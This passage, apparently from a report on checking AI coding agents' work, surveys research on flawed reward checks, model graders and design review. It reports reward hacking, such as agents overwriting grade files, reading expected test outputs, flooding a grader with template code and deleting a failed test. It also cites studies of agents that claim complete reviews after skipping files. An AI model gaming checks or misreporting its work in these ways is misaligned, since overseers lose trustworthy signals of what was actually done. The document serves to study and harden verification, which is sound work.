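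The outdated rules make drift measurable. Deleting one rule from a list changed the verdict for between 2.29% and 10.11% of all possible requests, depending on the rule, or about 12,600 wrong verdicts in the worst case. Yet training with one rule missing did no measurable harm. The check's scores were far too low, but it still ranked most explanations correctly, and this training method depends mainly on the ranking. A closed loop that accepts or rejects work relies on the verdict, so the same missing rule could do serious damage in that setting.

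The model grader, Claude Haiku, also did no measurable harm. The researchers had informally expected trouble because it initially scored the explanations at 0.884 on average, well above their true score, but its low selection error predicted the outcome better. This was a single run, though, and the grader's task was much easier than judging whether a patch is good, because it only had to list the facts in a short text and a formula then computed the score.

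Random misreading did more damage than one might expect from its error rates, because a single misread fact corrupts the reading of the whole explanation. With ten facts and a 15% error rate per fact, this happens to about 80% of explanations (1 − 0.85¹⁰).

Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that checks that overrate work are more dangerous than checks that underrate it. After adjusting for steps that produced no learning, they found 2.3 times as much damage from overrating for the same selection error. The unadjusted figures are less clear, because the recall-only check and 15% misreading had almost the same selection error and did about the same damage.

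### How far the results carry over

Training on the sufficiency check instead of the exact score did an average of 0.218 damage in the original runs, but the size of that damage did not replicate. When the researchers repeated the comparison ten times with different training software, two models and various settings, the damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096. There was some damage all ten times, and it was statistically clear in seven. The researchers tested several explanations for the difference from the original runs, including numerical precision, but none accounted for it.

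The selection errors in the table also come from an audit done after the original training runs, so they help explain those runs' results but weren't predictions of them. When the researchers used the original results to predict the damage in the first repetition, they expected 0.311 for the sufficiency check, but the actual damage was 0.084. An audit like this may identify a dangerous check, but it can't yet estimate how much harm the check will do.

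These results come from small models and one narrow task. The researchers also tried 14 real access policies, but the task was so easy that the models learned nothing from most training steps. On five of these policies that were held out of training, the padding model had the highest average true score of the six models, although the differences were within the margin of error. The "true" score is still a formula that someone chose, and it can score padding too highly.

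### Random and systematic errors

Studies of flawed checks seem to disagree about how much error training can tolerate, largely because they mix two kinds of error. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if its probability depends on something else about the task or the answer, such as a particular word. A model can learn to trigger a systematic error by producing that word, but it can't make a random error more likely.

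Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) studied mostly random errors in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems. For each group of attempts at the same problem, they reversed all the rewards with probability *p*. The final score stayed within 1 percentage point of the score from normal training at the tested values of *p* up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%, though the true losses could be larger given the uncertainty.

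A simple calculation explains why the model kept learning. If *A* is the adjustment the model should make after a group of attempts, reversing the rewards turns it into −*A*. The average adjustment is

(1 − *p*)*A* + *p*(−*A*) = (1 − 2*p*)*A*.

At *p* = 0.2 this is 0.6*A*, so the model learns in the right direction but more slowly. At *p* = 0.5 the reversed signals cancel out the correct ones. Reversing individual attempts at a rate of 10% seemed to do more harm than reversing whole groups, because it changes which attempts in a group look best.

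Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model met a problem, and they caution that this doesn't represent a check with persistent blind spots. When they replaced the tests with a 4-billion-parameter model grader, the score on the real tests peaked early and then fell while the grader's scores kept rising.

Egashira and colleagues trained models to add and subtract decimals with a deliberately flawed check, which accepted any answer that was correct or contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", OLMo3-7B learned to open with it and still reasoned mostly correctly, but its accuracy stalled at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a correct check. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. Rewarding the word had also rewarded the code-like text that usually comes with it, and the model wrote such text with an invented output, such as −33.0534 for a sum whose answer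 is 79.637.

A check's error rate at the start was a poor guide to how well the models did. One check accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one on either side. Another accepted them on only one side, so it made fewer errors at first. The models did worse with this second check, apparently because it steadily pushed their answers in one direction.

False rejections did less damage in these experiments. A check that rejected every correct answer written in English only delayed training, because Qwen learned to answer in Chinese.

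In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion for random errors on school mathematics problems. They report that false rejections hurt two small Qwen models more than false acceptances did, and that generating more attempts per problem didn't close the gap. The evidence that false rejections do more harm is weak, because they ran each setting once and the equation they fitted to the larger model's results treats the two errors almost alike. The equation also implausibly predicts that wrongly rejecting a quarter of the right answers would raise accuracy by about 8 points if the check made no other mistakes.

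Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the structure of a check's errors matters more than their rate. They cite an experiment on random errors in which false acceptances did more harm than false rejections. The effect of errors also depends on the model. In another study they cite, Qwen2.5-7B lost less than 4 points when 40% of questions had reversed rewards, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) attributes such differences to what the models learned before training with rewards. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so the overall findings may partly reflect how Qwen models behave.

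A systematic error does little harm in training if the model never learns to exploit it. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Gupta and Joshi compared training on ordinary, incomplete tests with training on stronger ones. They report that the weak tests inflated the training score by about 8 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged. In a closed loop, however, the same tests would let wrong programs into a project, whether or not the agent had learned to exploit the gaps in them.

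Whether the check makes the same mistake on different tasks also matters. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems, using a check that accepted one wrong answer to each. Before training, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. When the accepted wrong answer was different for every problem, training cut this share to 2.5%. When it was the same for all 64, the share ended at 16.0%, though it ranged from 2% to 56% over ten runs.

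The problems share one network, so when the check rejects an answer on one problem, the network becomes less likely to give that answer on others. An answer that the check accepts on every problem gets no such correction. Two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to accuracies up to 38 points apart. A fault in a test runner, which affects every task, is therefore probably worth fixing before unrelated gaps in individual tests that cause a similar number of errors.

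### Planting wrong answers

Most projects can't compute a true score, but they can run a rough version of the audit by collecting a few dozen pieces of work known to be right or wrong and running the check on them. The wrong ones should include shortcuts an agent might take, such as a function that returns stored answers or a patch that disables a test. If the check rejects all 60 wrong answers picked at random from a larger collection of wrong answers, we can be 95% confident that it accepts fewer than about 5% of that collection. This estimate doesn't cover shortcuts that nobody thought to include.

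Sampling a model's own attempts can find some of a check's flaws. In the study of incomplete tests, Gupta and Joshi report that 16 attempts per task were enough to predict where the tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of these false acceptances.

### Fuzzing the check

A program can also generate the wrong answers for testing a check. For *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) wrote three checks with common bugs and a stricter version of each. The checks covered mathematical answers, an agent's tool calls and short programs. A fuzzer then altered answers in ways chosen to expose errors in the checks, such as putting the right number in the text but a different number at the end. Cases that the buggy check accepted and the strict one rejected pointed to what needed fixing.

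| Check | Wrong answers the buggy version accepted | Most effective fix |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical answers | 83.2% | Require a clearly marked final answer |
| Tool calls | 86.9% | Check the values passed to the tool |
| Short programs | 55.7% | Stop accepting printed text as proof of a correct result |

The strict versions accepted none of these wrong answers, as expected, because Ray designed them to catch the same bugs. The tests on existing tools are more informative. The answer checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten mentioned the right number but didn't mark it as the final answer. Ray's rules require that marking, though another project's might not. The validator jsonschema accepted none of 80 bad tool calls, but only because it couldn't read any of them, so a report of its false acceptances alone would have made it look perfect.

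A search guided only by the buggy check's verdict easily found wrong answers that the check accepted. It chose from a fixed pool of answer templates and succeeded within two tries in 94 of 100 mathematics trials and 98 of 100 tool-call trials. A real model would probably need more tries, because the pool contained many wrong answers designed to pass the check.

### Attacking the grader

Trying wrong answers on a check tests whether it rejects them, but an agent that can run code may also attack the software around the check. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), a benchmark of long coding projects, describes attacks on early versions of its graders. In a file-server task, a background process overwrote the file that held the grade. In a task about the Go programming language, a program read the expected outputs from disk and passed 62 of 133 tests. In another, a configuration change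 switched off the warnings that the grader was looking for.

An attack on a speed test for BoringSSL, an encryption library, reused stored outputs, as some GPU kernels had done. It made one function appear 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The grader stopped this by changing the inputs on every timed call. Other repairs include running the agent's code without permission to read the expected outputs and sending the grade through a channel the agent can't write to.

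An audit also goes out of date as models improve, as Rajan found when a newer model attacked the SWE-bench tests. Gupta and Joshi cite a check that had no answer key and rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. They recommend measuring a check's errors on the output of the model being trained, at the start and end of training. The equivalent for a closed loop is to repeat the audit whenever a new model takes over, using that model's attempts as well as the old planted answers.

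## Language models as graders

For some work, nobody can write the check as a program. A test can confirm that a web page loads and its buttons respond, but not that the page looks good or that a report is sound. People can judge both, but not thousands of times a night, so developers often use a language model instead.

The simplest model grader gets the finished work and returns a score. According to *The Verification Horizon*, such graders tend to be subjective, apply their criteria inconsistently and overlook faults. The usual remedy is a rubric, a list of separate items that the grader scores one at a time.

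### Splitting a judgement into items

Suppose someone asks for a hotel booking page with a red "Book now" button and a form that rejects past dates. A model that gives one overall score may rate an attractive page highly even if the form accepts yesterday's date. With a rubric, the model scores the button's colour and the handling of past dates separately, so an attractive design can't make up for a failure on either.

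The Qwen team's judge for web pages receives screenshots, the full source code, the original request and a batch of items. It scores each item from 0 to 10 and gives reasons. The instructions are meant to prevent generous marking. An item that asks for a red button fails if the button is blue, even if it works, and any feature the judge describes as partial must score between 4 and 7. A task has 25.9 items on average. About 38% of them concern what the page does and 19% its content, and the rest cover looks, layout, ease of use and technical quality.

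The paper reports that human annotators also agreed with each other more often when they had a rubric, partly because they were less inclined to favour attractive pages that didn't work. But a rubric contains only what its writer thought of, so a page can satisfy all 26 items and still feel clumsy. The paper lists this lack of polish as an open problem.

### Ranking models and comparing pages

The team compared its judge with human annotators on 671 tasks and eight models. It tried two judge models, each with a default and a strict prompt. A rank correlation of 1 means the judge and the annotators put the eight models in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated.

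| Judge model | Prompt | Rank correlation | Agreement on single comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Default | 0.810 | 40.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Strict | 0.810 | 41.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | Default | 0.905 | 34.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | Strict | 0.905 | 36.1% |

The published statistics imply that the judges put 24 or 25 of the 28 possible pairs of the eight models in the same order as people did. But on 15,698 individual comparisons, the judges agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time.

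The low figure is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report how ties were counted. If there were no ties, random guessing would agree with people half the time, so these judges would be worse than chance, which is hard to believe given how well they rank models. More likely, people could declare a tie, and it counted as a disagreement if only the person or only the judge declared one.

With an overall agreement of 40%, the judge's accuracy on a single comparison could be anything from poor to fairly good, depending on how often people called a tie. If people called 30% of the comparisons a tie and the judge, which combines some 26 scores, almost never did, the two would agree on 57% of the comparisons where people had a preference. If people called half of the comparisons a tie, that figure would be 80%.

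A leaderboard can rank models correctly even when single comparisons are unreliable, because it averages over many tasks. Suppose one of two models always makes the better page, but the judge picks that page only 55% of the time. Over 671 independent tasks, the better model still has about a 99.5% chance of winning most of the comparisons. A closed loop has to accept or reject one page, or keep one of two versions. The same judge is barely better than a coin flip at that decision, and the loop can't average out its errors across tasks.

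A good leaderboard judge may be the wrong judge for a loop. Qwen3.6-Max ordered one more pair of models correctly than Qwen3.7-Plus did, but it agreed with people less often on single comparisons. The choice of prompt also matters more in a loop. The strict prompt lowered the scores without changing the order of the models, so a leaderboard would stay the same, but a loop that accepts pages that score at least 8 would start to reject some that it used to accept.

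### Longer code for higher scores

Averaging removes random errors but leaves systematic ones, which a model in training can learn to exploit, as happened with the check that accepted any answer containing "python". The Qwen team trained a model on rewards from judges that relied on source code and static screenshots, and the model learned to raise its scores by writing ever longer styling and behaviour code.

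A screenshot shows a page in only one state, so the judge has to look for most interactive features in the code. On the booking page, a long function for checking dates looks like evidence that the form rejects past dates, even if nothing calls it.

The team's interactive judge operates the page instead. A planning model reads the request and a description of the page, then writes a complete list of actions, such as entering yesterday's date and pressing "Book now". A program carries them out in a real browser and records the screen, any changes to the page and any error messages. The judge then scores the recording against the rubric. If the form accepts yesterday's date, the recording shows it, no matter how long the date-checking function is.

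With this judge as the reward, code length stayed stable and the model scored higher on tests than with the other judges. The team attributes this to the reward now coming from the page's behaviour rather than its source code. That can't be the whole explanation, because the interactive judge still receives the source code, and long code could still raise the score it gives. The difference is that this judge can also check the code against a recording.

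Planning all the actions in advance takes less compute than having an agent choose each click, and it keeps one bad click from leading to another. But the plan can't adapt. If a cookie notice covers the form, the remaining clicks may miss the form, and a working page may fail the check. Features outside the plan go untested.

The team also had the interactive judge select the best of four attempts at each task and trained an intermediate version of Qwen3.7-Plus on the selected pages. The model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. Some of that gain may come from the extra training rather than the selection, since the comparison doesn't include a model trained on randomly chosen attempts.

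The interactive judge is also somewhat noisy. When the team scored the same recordings five times, one model's rating varied by 26 points, while the two models in the test were about 40 points apart. Each rating covers 300 tasks, so a single page's score probably varies much more.

### An evaluator for whole projects

The same problem is harder when the agent builds an entire program from a written description. A full test suite could need hundreds of tests, and different designs fail in different ways. The Qwen team therefore used a second agent as an evaluator. It turns the description into a checklist, examines the project and gives it an overall score.

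The team tested the evaluator on 104 tasks that already had test suites, collecting up to four finished projects for each task. It checked how often the evaluator gave its highest score to the project that did best on the tests. Each new version of the evaluator's instructions addressed a fault in the previous version.

| Version | Main change to the instructions | Best project chosen |
|---|---|---|
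| 1 | Run tests instead of only reading the code | 57.9% |
| 2 | Try the program as a whole | 63.9% |
| 3 | Don't repair the project, reuse its tests or excuse its failures | 62.4% |
| 4 | Read only the code that matters | 67.4% |
| 5 | Follow long lists of banned commands and extra procedures | 59.6% |

The faults that prompted version 3 would be serious in a feedback loop. The evaluator had sometimes fixed a bug in the project before scoring it, or argued that a failing test didn't matter because the project's behaviour was acceptable. Version 5 did worse than version 4, apparently because the model couldn't follow so many rules at once. But with about 100 tasks, a difference of four or five points could easily be due to chance.

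All the results in the table come from Qwen-Plus. With the version 4 instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the best project 70.4% of the time, the highest rate of the four models tested. Another of these measures uses pairs of projects with different test scores. The paper counts a pair as +1 if the evaluator orders it correctly, −1 if wrongly, and 0 if it gives both projects the same score. Claude's average was 0.579.

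Choosing the best of four projects is easier than deciding whether a project is good enough. The instructions define a score of 8 as a pass. The 139 projects that Claude passed averaged 0.615 out of 1 on the test suites, and the 30 that it gave a 10 averaged 0.721. The tests may account for some of these low scores, since a test suite written for one design can reject another. But a loop that accepted every project Claude passed would probably accept a lot of unfinished work.

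The evaluator is more useful for selecting training data, where some bad examples do little harm. A model trained on 9,139 attempts that the evaluator had passed scored 23.5 on new tasks, compared with 21.6 for one trained on the same number of randomly chosen attempts. A model trained on all 19,050 attempts scored 24.8, so the evaluator mainly reduced the amount of training data needed.

### An answer the grader couldn't read

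Meta's Gaia2 benchmark tests agents that use apps on a simulated phone. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent in training learned to confuse the language model that graded it.

People wrote the correct actions for each task, such as replying to a particular email or adding a calendar entry. The verifier compares these with every action the agent took that changed something. It uses exact matching where only one value is right, such as which email the agent replied to. It uses a model grader only for free text, such as to check whether a message says what it should.

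In search tasks, the agent's only such action is to send the user an answer, so the verdict depends almost entirely on the model grader. In one task, the agent had to find the contact with whom the user had the most calendar events. It sent a long block of nested conditional template code that contained no name, and the grader accepted it. During training, the agent had learned to put increasingly complex code into its answers because such code overwhelmed the grader.

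The researchers fixed the verifier by having the grader also check each message's style, using the same criterion for every task. They report that this stopped the exploit and prevented reward hacking in later training.

To test the verifier, they altered correct sequences of actions, knowing whether each change would keep the sequence correct or make it wrong, and checked that the verdicts matched. They point out that this catches only the mistakes someone anticipated, so they also labelled 450 real runs by hand and compared the verifier with a single model that received all the actions and criteria at once. Both used Llama 3.3 70B.

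| | Full verifier | Model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the human labels | 98% | 72% |
| Accepted runs that were right | 99% | 53% |
| Right runs that it accepted | 95% | 83% |

These figures imply that the model alone accepted about a third of the wrong runs, while the full verifier accepted around 0.5%. If an agent with unlimited retries gets a hard task right on 10% of its attempts, about 78% of the accepted results would be wrong with the model alone, compared with about 4% with the full verifier.

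Newer models didn't improve the verifier, which accepted only 89% of correct runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the grader, perhaps because the researchers had written the prompts for Llama. The full verifier's advantage came from limiting the model to narrow questions and using exact matching for the rest. The model grader that did no harm in the access-rule experiment had a similarly narrow task.

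The 450 runs came from agents attempting the benchmark, none of which had been trained to beat this verifier. The 99% figure may therefore not hold during training, where the researchers found the exploit.

### Spotify's layers

Spotify also combines a model grader with ordinary programs, but its grader judges whether the agent changed more than it should have, which the programs can't measure. The formatter, build and tests run first and give the agent quick feedback, but a tidy rewrite of a neighbouring file would pass them even if nobody asked for it.

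The model grader runs only after all these programs have finished, and compares the change with the prompt. It most often vetoes a change because the agent has gone beyond its instructions.

At the veto and recovery rates given earlier, 1,000 sessions would produce about 250 vetoes and 125 recoveries. The recoveries don't show that the vetoes were right, because an agent can satisfy a mistaken grader by removing a change that the task needed. An engineer could estimate roughly how many vetoes were right by reading 60 of the vetoed changes. At ten minutes each, this would cost $900 at the rate used earlier.

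The outer layer is slower. After the agent opens a pull request, the project's own automated build and tests run on it, and an engineer reviews it. When Spotify described the system in December 2025, the agent couldn't yet respond to failures at this stage, so an engineer had to deal with them, but the company planned to close this loop too. The inner checks ran only on Linux machines with x86 processors, so they couldn't cover iPhone apps, which need a Mac to build.

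### Why the agent's own report is not a check

Spotify says its grader receives the code changes and the prompt but not the agent's summary of its work. Leaving out the summary is sensible because agents often misreport what they have done.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured this with a set of tasks called OverclaimBench. They asked agents running twelve models to review collections of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service or check mathematical proofs before publication. Each collection fit within the model's context window. They also asked each agent to explain how it had scoped its review.

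The researchers used the record of the agent's commands to determine which files it had opened. They set a lenient standard, counting a file as opened if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. A model grader then compared the agent's report with the list of opened files. The researchers had also planted one to four defects in each collection.

| What the agent did | Share of 1,140 runs | Planted defects missed |
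|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and said so | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Skipped files without mentioning it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents skipped files in about two-thirds of the runs, and in 80.4% of those they didn't tell the user. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. A loop that accepted any review the agent called complete would have accepted many that had missed a defect.

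The agents that admitted skipping files missed the most defects, partly because many of their runs were proof reviews, where defects were harder to find. But their users knew the review was incomplete and could ask for the rest.

In a separate experiment with six models, the researchers required the main agent to delegate parts of the review to other agents. More of these reviews covered every file, but when a review was still incomplete, the report omitted this fact in 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the model.

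Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may be part of the cause. If a grader sees only the final report, an agent that claims to have finished can score higher than one that admits it left work undone. OpenAI has blamed such graders for false claims by its o3 model, and later trained models to admit failure on impossible tasks. The GPT-5.6 models came after that change, but 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading.

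These rates come from only five scenarios, all demanding reviews designed to require thoroughness. Serious cases are much rarer in everyday work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. In one, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported the tests as converted. Other agents falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work, so a loop shouldn't rely on an agent's report of another check's verdict either. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Zhang, 2026) reports that users sent an average of 4.3 further messages to deal with a false or unsupported claim.

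A program can compare the files the agent opened with the files it was supposed to review, as the researchers did. If any are missing, the loop can send the agent back with a list of them. But this check is only a proxy for a careful review. In 17.8% of the runs that opened every file, the agent read less than half of the lines. An agent held to this check could also learn to open each file and read one line.

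Agents are also poor judges of finished code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) found that agents asked whether an implementation was correct were right only 53% of the time. The researchers also gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code from the previous one. The agents submitted their work once their own tests passed, often with mistakes those tests had missed. They completed 51% of the chains.

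Completion rose to 59% when the agent was told only that verification had failed and had one chance to repair each mistake the hidden tests found. The repairs also increased the share of chains in which a previously passing test broke at some point, by 3 to 9 percentage points. Agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their mistakes after this message, and between a quarter and a half when it also named the failing test.

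## Architectural changes

A program's architecture consists of its main parts and the ways they depend on each other. Suppose 40 files in an online shop's code, from the checkout page to the monthly sales report, contact the card company or read the payments table. The owner wants to add a second payment provider and asks an agent to split out a payment module first. Afterwards, the rest of the code should call a few of the module's functions, such as "charge" and "refund", and only the module should deal with card companies and the payments table.

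### Why a cheap check is hard to find

A lint violation usually has one or two acceptable fixes, but there are many acceptable ways to build a payment module. It could be a folder in the shop's program or a separate program that the shop contacts over a network. It could handle gift cards or leave them to the checkout page. Two experienced engineers could disagree on both points and each produce a good module. Tests written for one design may reject the other, just as SWE-bench's tests reject a correct fix that uses a different function name from the one in the tests.

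An analyser can confirm within seconds that a lint fix removed a warning, but the benefit of an architectural change can take years to appear. Suppose an agent moves a shop's payment code from 40 files into one module. The shop behaves exactly as before, and the benefit comes when someone adds a second payment provider by editing that module instead of 40 files. If the split takes 40 hours and saves 8 hours on each later change to payments, recovering the time takes five changes, or two and a half years at two changes a year. Even then, nobody knows how long those changes would have taken under a different design, because nobody built it.

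A lint warning also shows which line to look at. But the payment split touches 40 files, and the worst mistake may be in another file that the agent never opened, such as a nightly script that copies the payments table for the accountant. Even for lint warnings, CodeCureAgent failed much more often when a repair spanned several files.

Most lint repairs don't require changes to the tests, but this one does. Checkout tests typically replace the function that contacts the card company with a fake one, so that running them doesn't charge anybody. When that function moves, the tests fail even if the new code is correct. The agent has to rewrite them, so the same agent ends up writing both the code and the tests meant to check it.

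Finally, anyone can undo a lint fix by restoring a few lines, but undoing the split after six months would be a separate project, because other features depend on the new module by then and the company may have moved its payment records to a new table. If the agent has made one structural change a week in the meantime, 26 more changes may depend on the first.

Even a small change can make a design worse while passing the automated checks. *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent* (Doernenburg, 2026) describes adding support for the code-hosting site GitLab to CCMenu, a Mac application that shows the status of software builds. Only some requests to GitLab need an access token. An agent running Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote functions that always required one, and the compiler later rejected a call that might not have a token. The agent fixed the error by passing an empty string whenever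 the token was missing.

The program then compiled and worked, but the repair introduced a second way to mark a token as optional, which every caller would have to copy. CCMenu already had a standard way, and the better repair was to add a question mark to the function's declaration. A loop that relied on the compiler would have kept the worse version, and it took an experienced reader to notice the problem. This is one developer's experience, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed less correction.

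### What maintainers reject

Open-source maintainers decide which changes go into their projects, so their judgement is a natural standard for design. METR's March 2026 study of SWE-bench Verified compared that judgement with the benchmark's tests. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models, most of which had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged. They didn't know which patches came from people.

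The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the merge rates still averaged about 24 percentage points below the test scores. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would have failed review.

Human review is also noisy. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written patches that their own projects had once merged, although on average they rated these patches about 90% of the way to mergeable. They were reviewing old issues without their usual automated checks, which may explain some of the disagreement. A closed loop that treated one maintainer's verdict as final would also wrongly reject some patches.

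Maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to solve the problem. Tests are supposed to catch the last two, so some of the gap comes from weak tests rather than design. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also had more patches that passed without solving the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models.

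METR doesn't claim that agents can't pass review. The agents had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after a reviewer comments on it. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, and current agents may do better.

The human patches in this study averaged about 17 lines, closer in size to a lint fix than to a payment module. METR's *Research Update* (2025) covers 18 larger tasks from two projects, with human patches averaging over 500 lines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the projects' tests in 38% of its runs. METR's researchers read 15 of its pull requests, including four that had passed, and found none ready to merge. All four included too few tests, three had inadequate documentation, and three had formatting or type problems. The researchers estimated that each would take an average of 26 minutes to repair, compared with the average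 of 1.3 hours people had needed to do the tasks from scratch.

Four patches are far too few to show that the mergeable share of passing patches falls from about half to zero as patches grow from 17 lines to 500. If the true share were 53%, there would still be a 5% chance of finding no mergeable patches among four. The reviews also differed, because the earlier one counted missing tests as a fault, while maintainers in the later one were told to ignore them.

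A long patch isn't necessarily an architectural change, either. One of the 18 tasks was to add a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji in half. The patch needed tests and documentation, but it didn't reorganise anything.

### Acceptance by type of task

*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of pull requests that projects merged, out of 7,156 that five agents submitted between December 2024 and July 2025. The table shows seven of the paper's task types.

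| Type of task | Merged |
|---|---|
| Chores (routine maintenance) | 84.0% |
| Documentation | 82.1% |
| Refactoring | 71.2% |
| New features | 66.1% |
| Bug fixes | 66.0% |
| Tests | 61.5% |
| Performance | 55.4% |

Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does, so the payment split would count as refactoring. Refactoring changes are accepted more often than features and bug fixes, which is surprising if architecture is so hard to get right. One reason may be that the category also includes trivial changes, such as renaming a variable.

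An acceptance rate also depends on how closely people look. Suppose 60% of an agent's work is right in each of two categories. Reviewers accept all the correct work, but they catch 80% of the bad work in one category and 40% in the other. They will accept 68% of the first and 84% of the second, although the work is equally good. That gap is about as large as the one between features and chores. Pinna and colleagues suggest that reviewers may be less strict about documentation. The same could be true of a refactoring that passes all the tests, since the program appears to work as before.

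Some evidence suggests that review was often light. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) studied the larger set of 33,596 pull requests from which the 7,156 came, and found that 90.6% had no recorded review comments. For OpenAI's Codex, the figure was 98.2%. Maintainers may have read some of these changes carefully and merged them without commenting. Pinna and colleagues had also kept only pull requests with at least one review or comment from someone other than the creator, though one comment doesn't show that anyone considered the design.

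In the larger set, the advantage of refactoring varies by agent. Projects merged GitHub Copilot's refactorings more often than its features (48% versus 38%), but merged Codex's refactorings and features at nearly the same rate (80% and 81%).

### Later tasks as a delayed check

A good design makes a program easier to change, so one way to test a design is to change the program. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) does this with 36 problems divided into 196 steps. An agent writes a program for the first step of each problem, then extends its own code at each later step without any record of its earlier conversations. The instructions describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent has to choose the internal design.

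In one problem, an agent builds a tool that searches source code, at first only in Python files. The second step adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches based on the structure of the code rather than its text, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that writes Python-specific logic throughout the program can pass the first step's tests but may have to rewrite much of the program at the second and fifth steps. An agent that gives each language its own component mostly has to add components, so the later steps reveal a difference that the first step's tests could not.

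None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of the steps. Each step's tests include those from earlier steps, so one unrepaired mistake at the start can make every later step fail. Without the earlier tests, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of the steps. The average cost of a step more than doubled between the start of a problem and the end, possibly because later steps are harder.

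Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. To calculate it, they give each function a weight of

complexity × √(lines of code),

where complexity is the number of independent paths through the function. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10.

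Suppose a program has one function with 100 lines and a complexity of 21, which gives it a weight of 210. Three other functions each have 36 lines, a complexity of 5 and a weight of 30. Erosion is 210 / 300, or 70%.

Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs, and verbosity during 75.5%. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps, partly because the agent wrote nearly identical code for each of seven options. The agents' programs averaged 68% erosion and 44% verbosity, compared with 34% and 19% for 473 open-source Python projects. The open-source projects also had plenty of time to erode, but they aren't a random sample of human code, because people keep and maintain the ones they find useful.

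It is less clear whether these scores measure how hard a program is to extend. A prompt that listed bad habits to avoid cut GPT-5.5's average erosion from 49% to 21%, but the share of steps at which the model passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. If erosion were the main reason for the failures, the cleaner programs should have done better. Three to eight steps may be too few for the benefit to appear, or the prompt may have distracted the agent from the task. Either way, a loop shouldn't accept a design just because its erosion is low. An agent could bring the score in the worked example to zero by cutting the large function into arbitrary pieces, each with a complexity of 10 or less.

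Multi-step SWE, by Zeng and colleagues, uses newer models and much larger steps, and allows two to four hours for each step. Its 69 tasks have 5 to 15 steps each. The best of nine models, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of the steps but completed the whole task in only 18.5% of its attempts. There were 38 tasks that no model completed.

Across all nine models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a pass and 14.1% of those that followed a failure. The gap could arise because early mistakes ruin later work, but differences in difficulty between tasks could also produce it. Suppose agents pass 90% of the steps in half of the tasks and 10% in the other half, and no step affects the next. They would pass 82% of the steps that follow a pass and 18% of those that follow a failure.

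To separate the two explanations, researchers could start each step from a correct solution to the earlier steps and measure how much the pass rate rises, as Zeng and colleagues plan to do. Even if early mistakes turn out to matter, some will be ordinary bugs rather than poor designs, because most of the graders retest earlier behaviour.

The most difficult tasks require an agent to build a system and then update it for successive versions of a standard. Agents completed 2.9% of these tasks across all models, compared with 15.0% of the tasks about making code faster. In one of the difficult tasks, the agent writes an interpreter for the programming language Lua. Version 5.3 introduces a separate integer type, which changes the results of some calculations. An interpreter that assumes in hundreds of places that all numbers have the same type is correct for earlier versions but takes a lot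 of work to update for 5.3.

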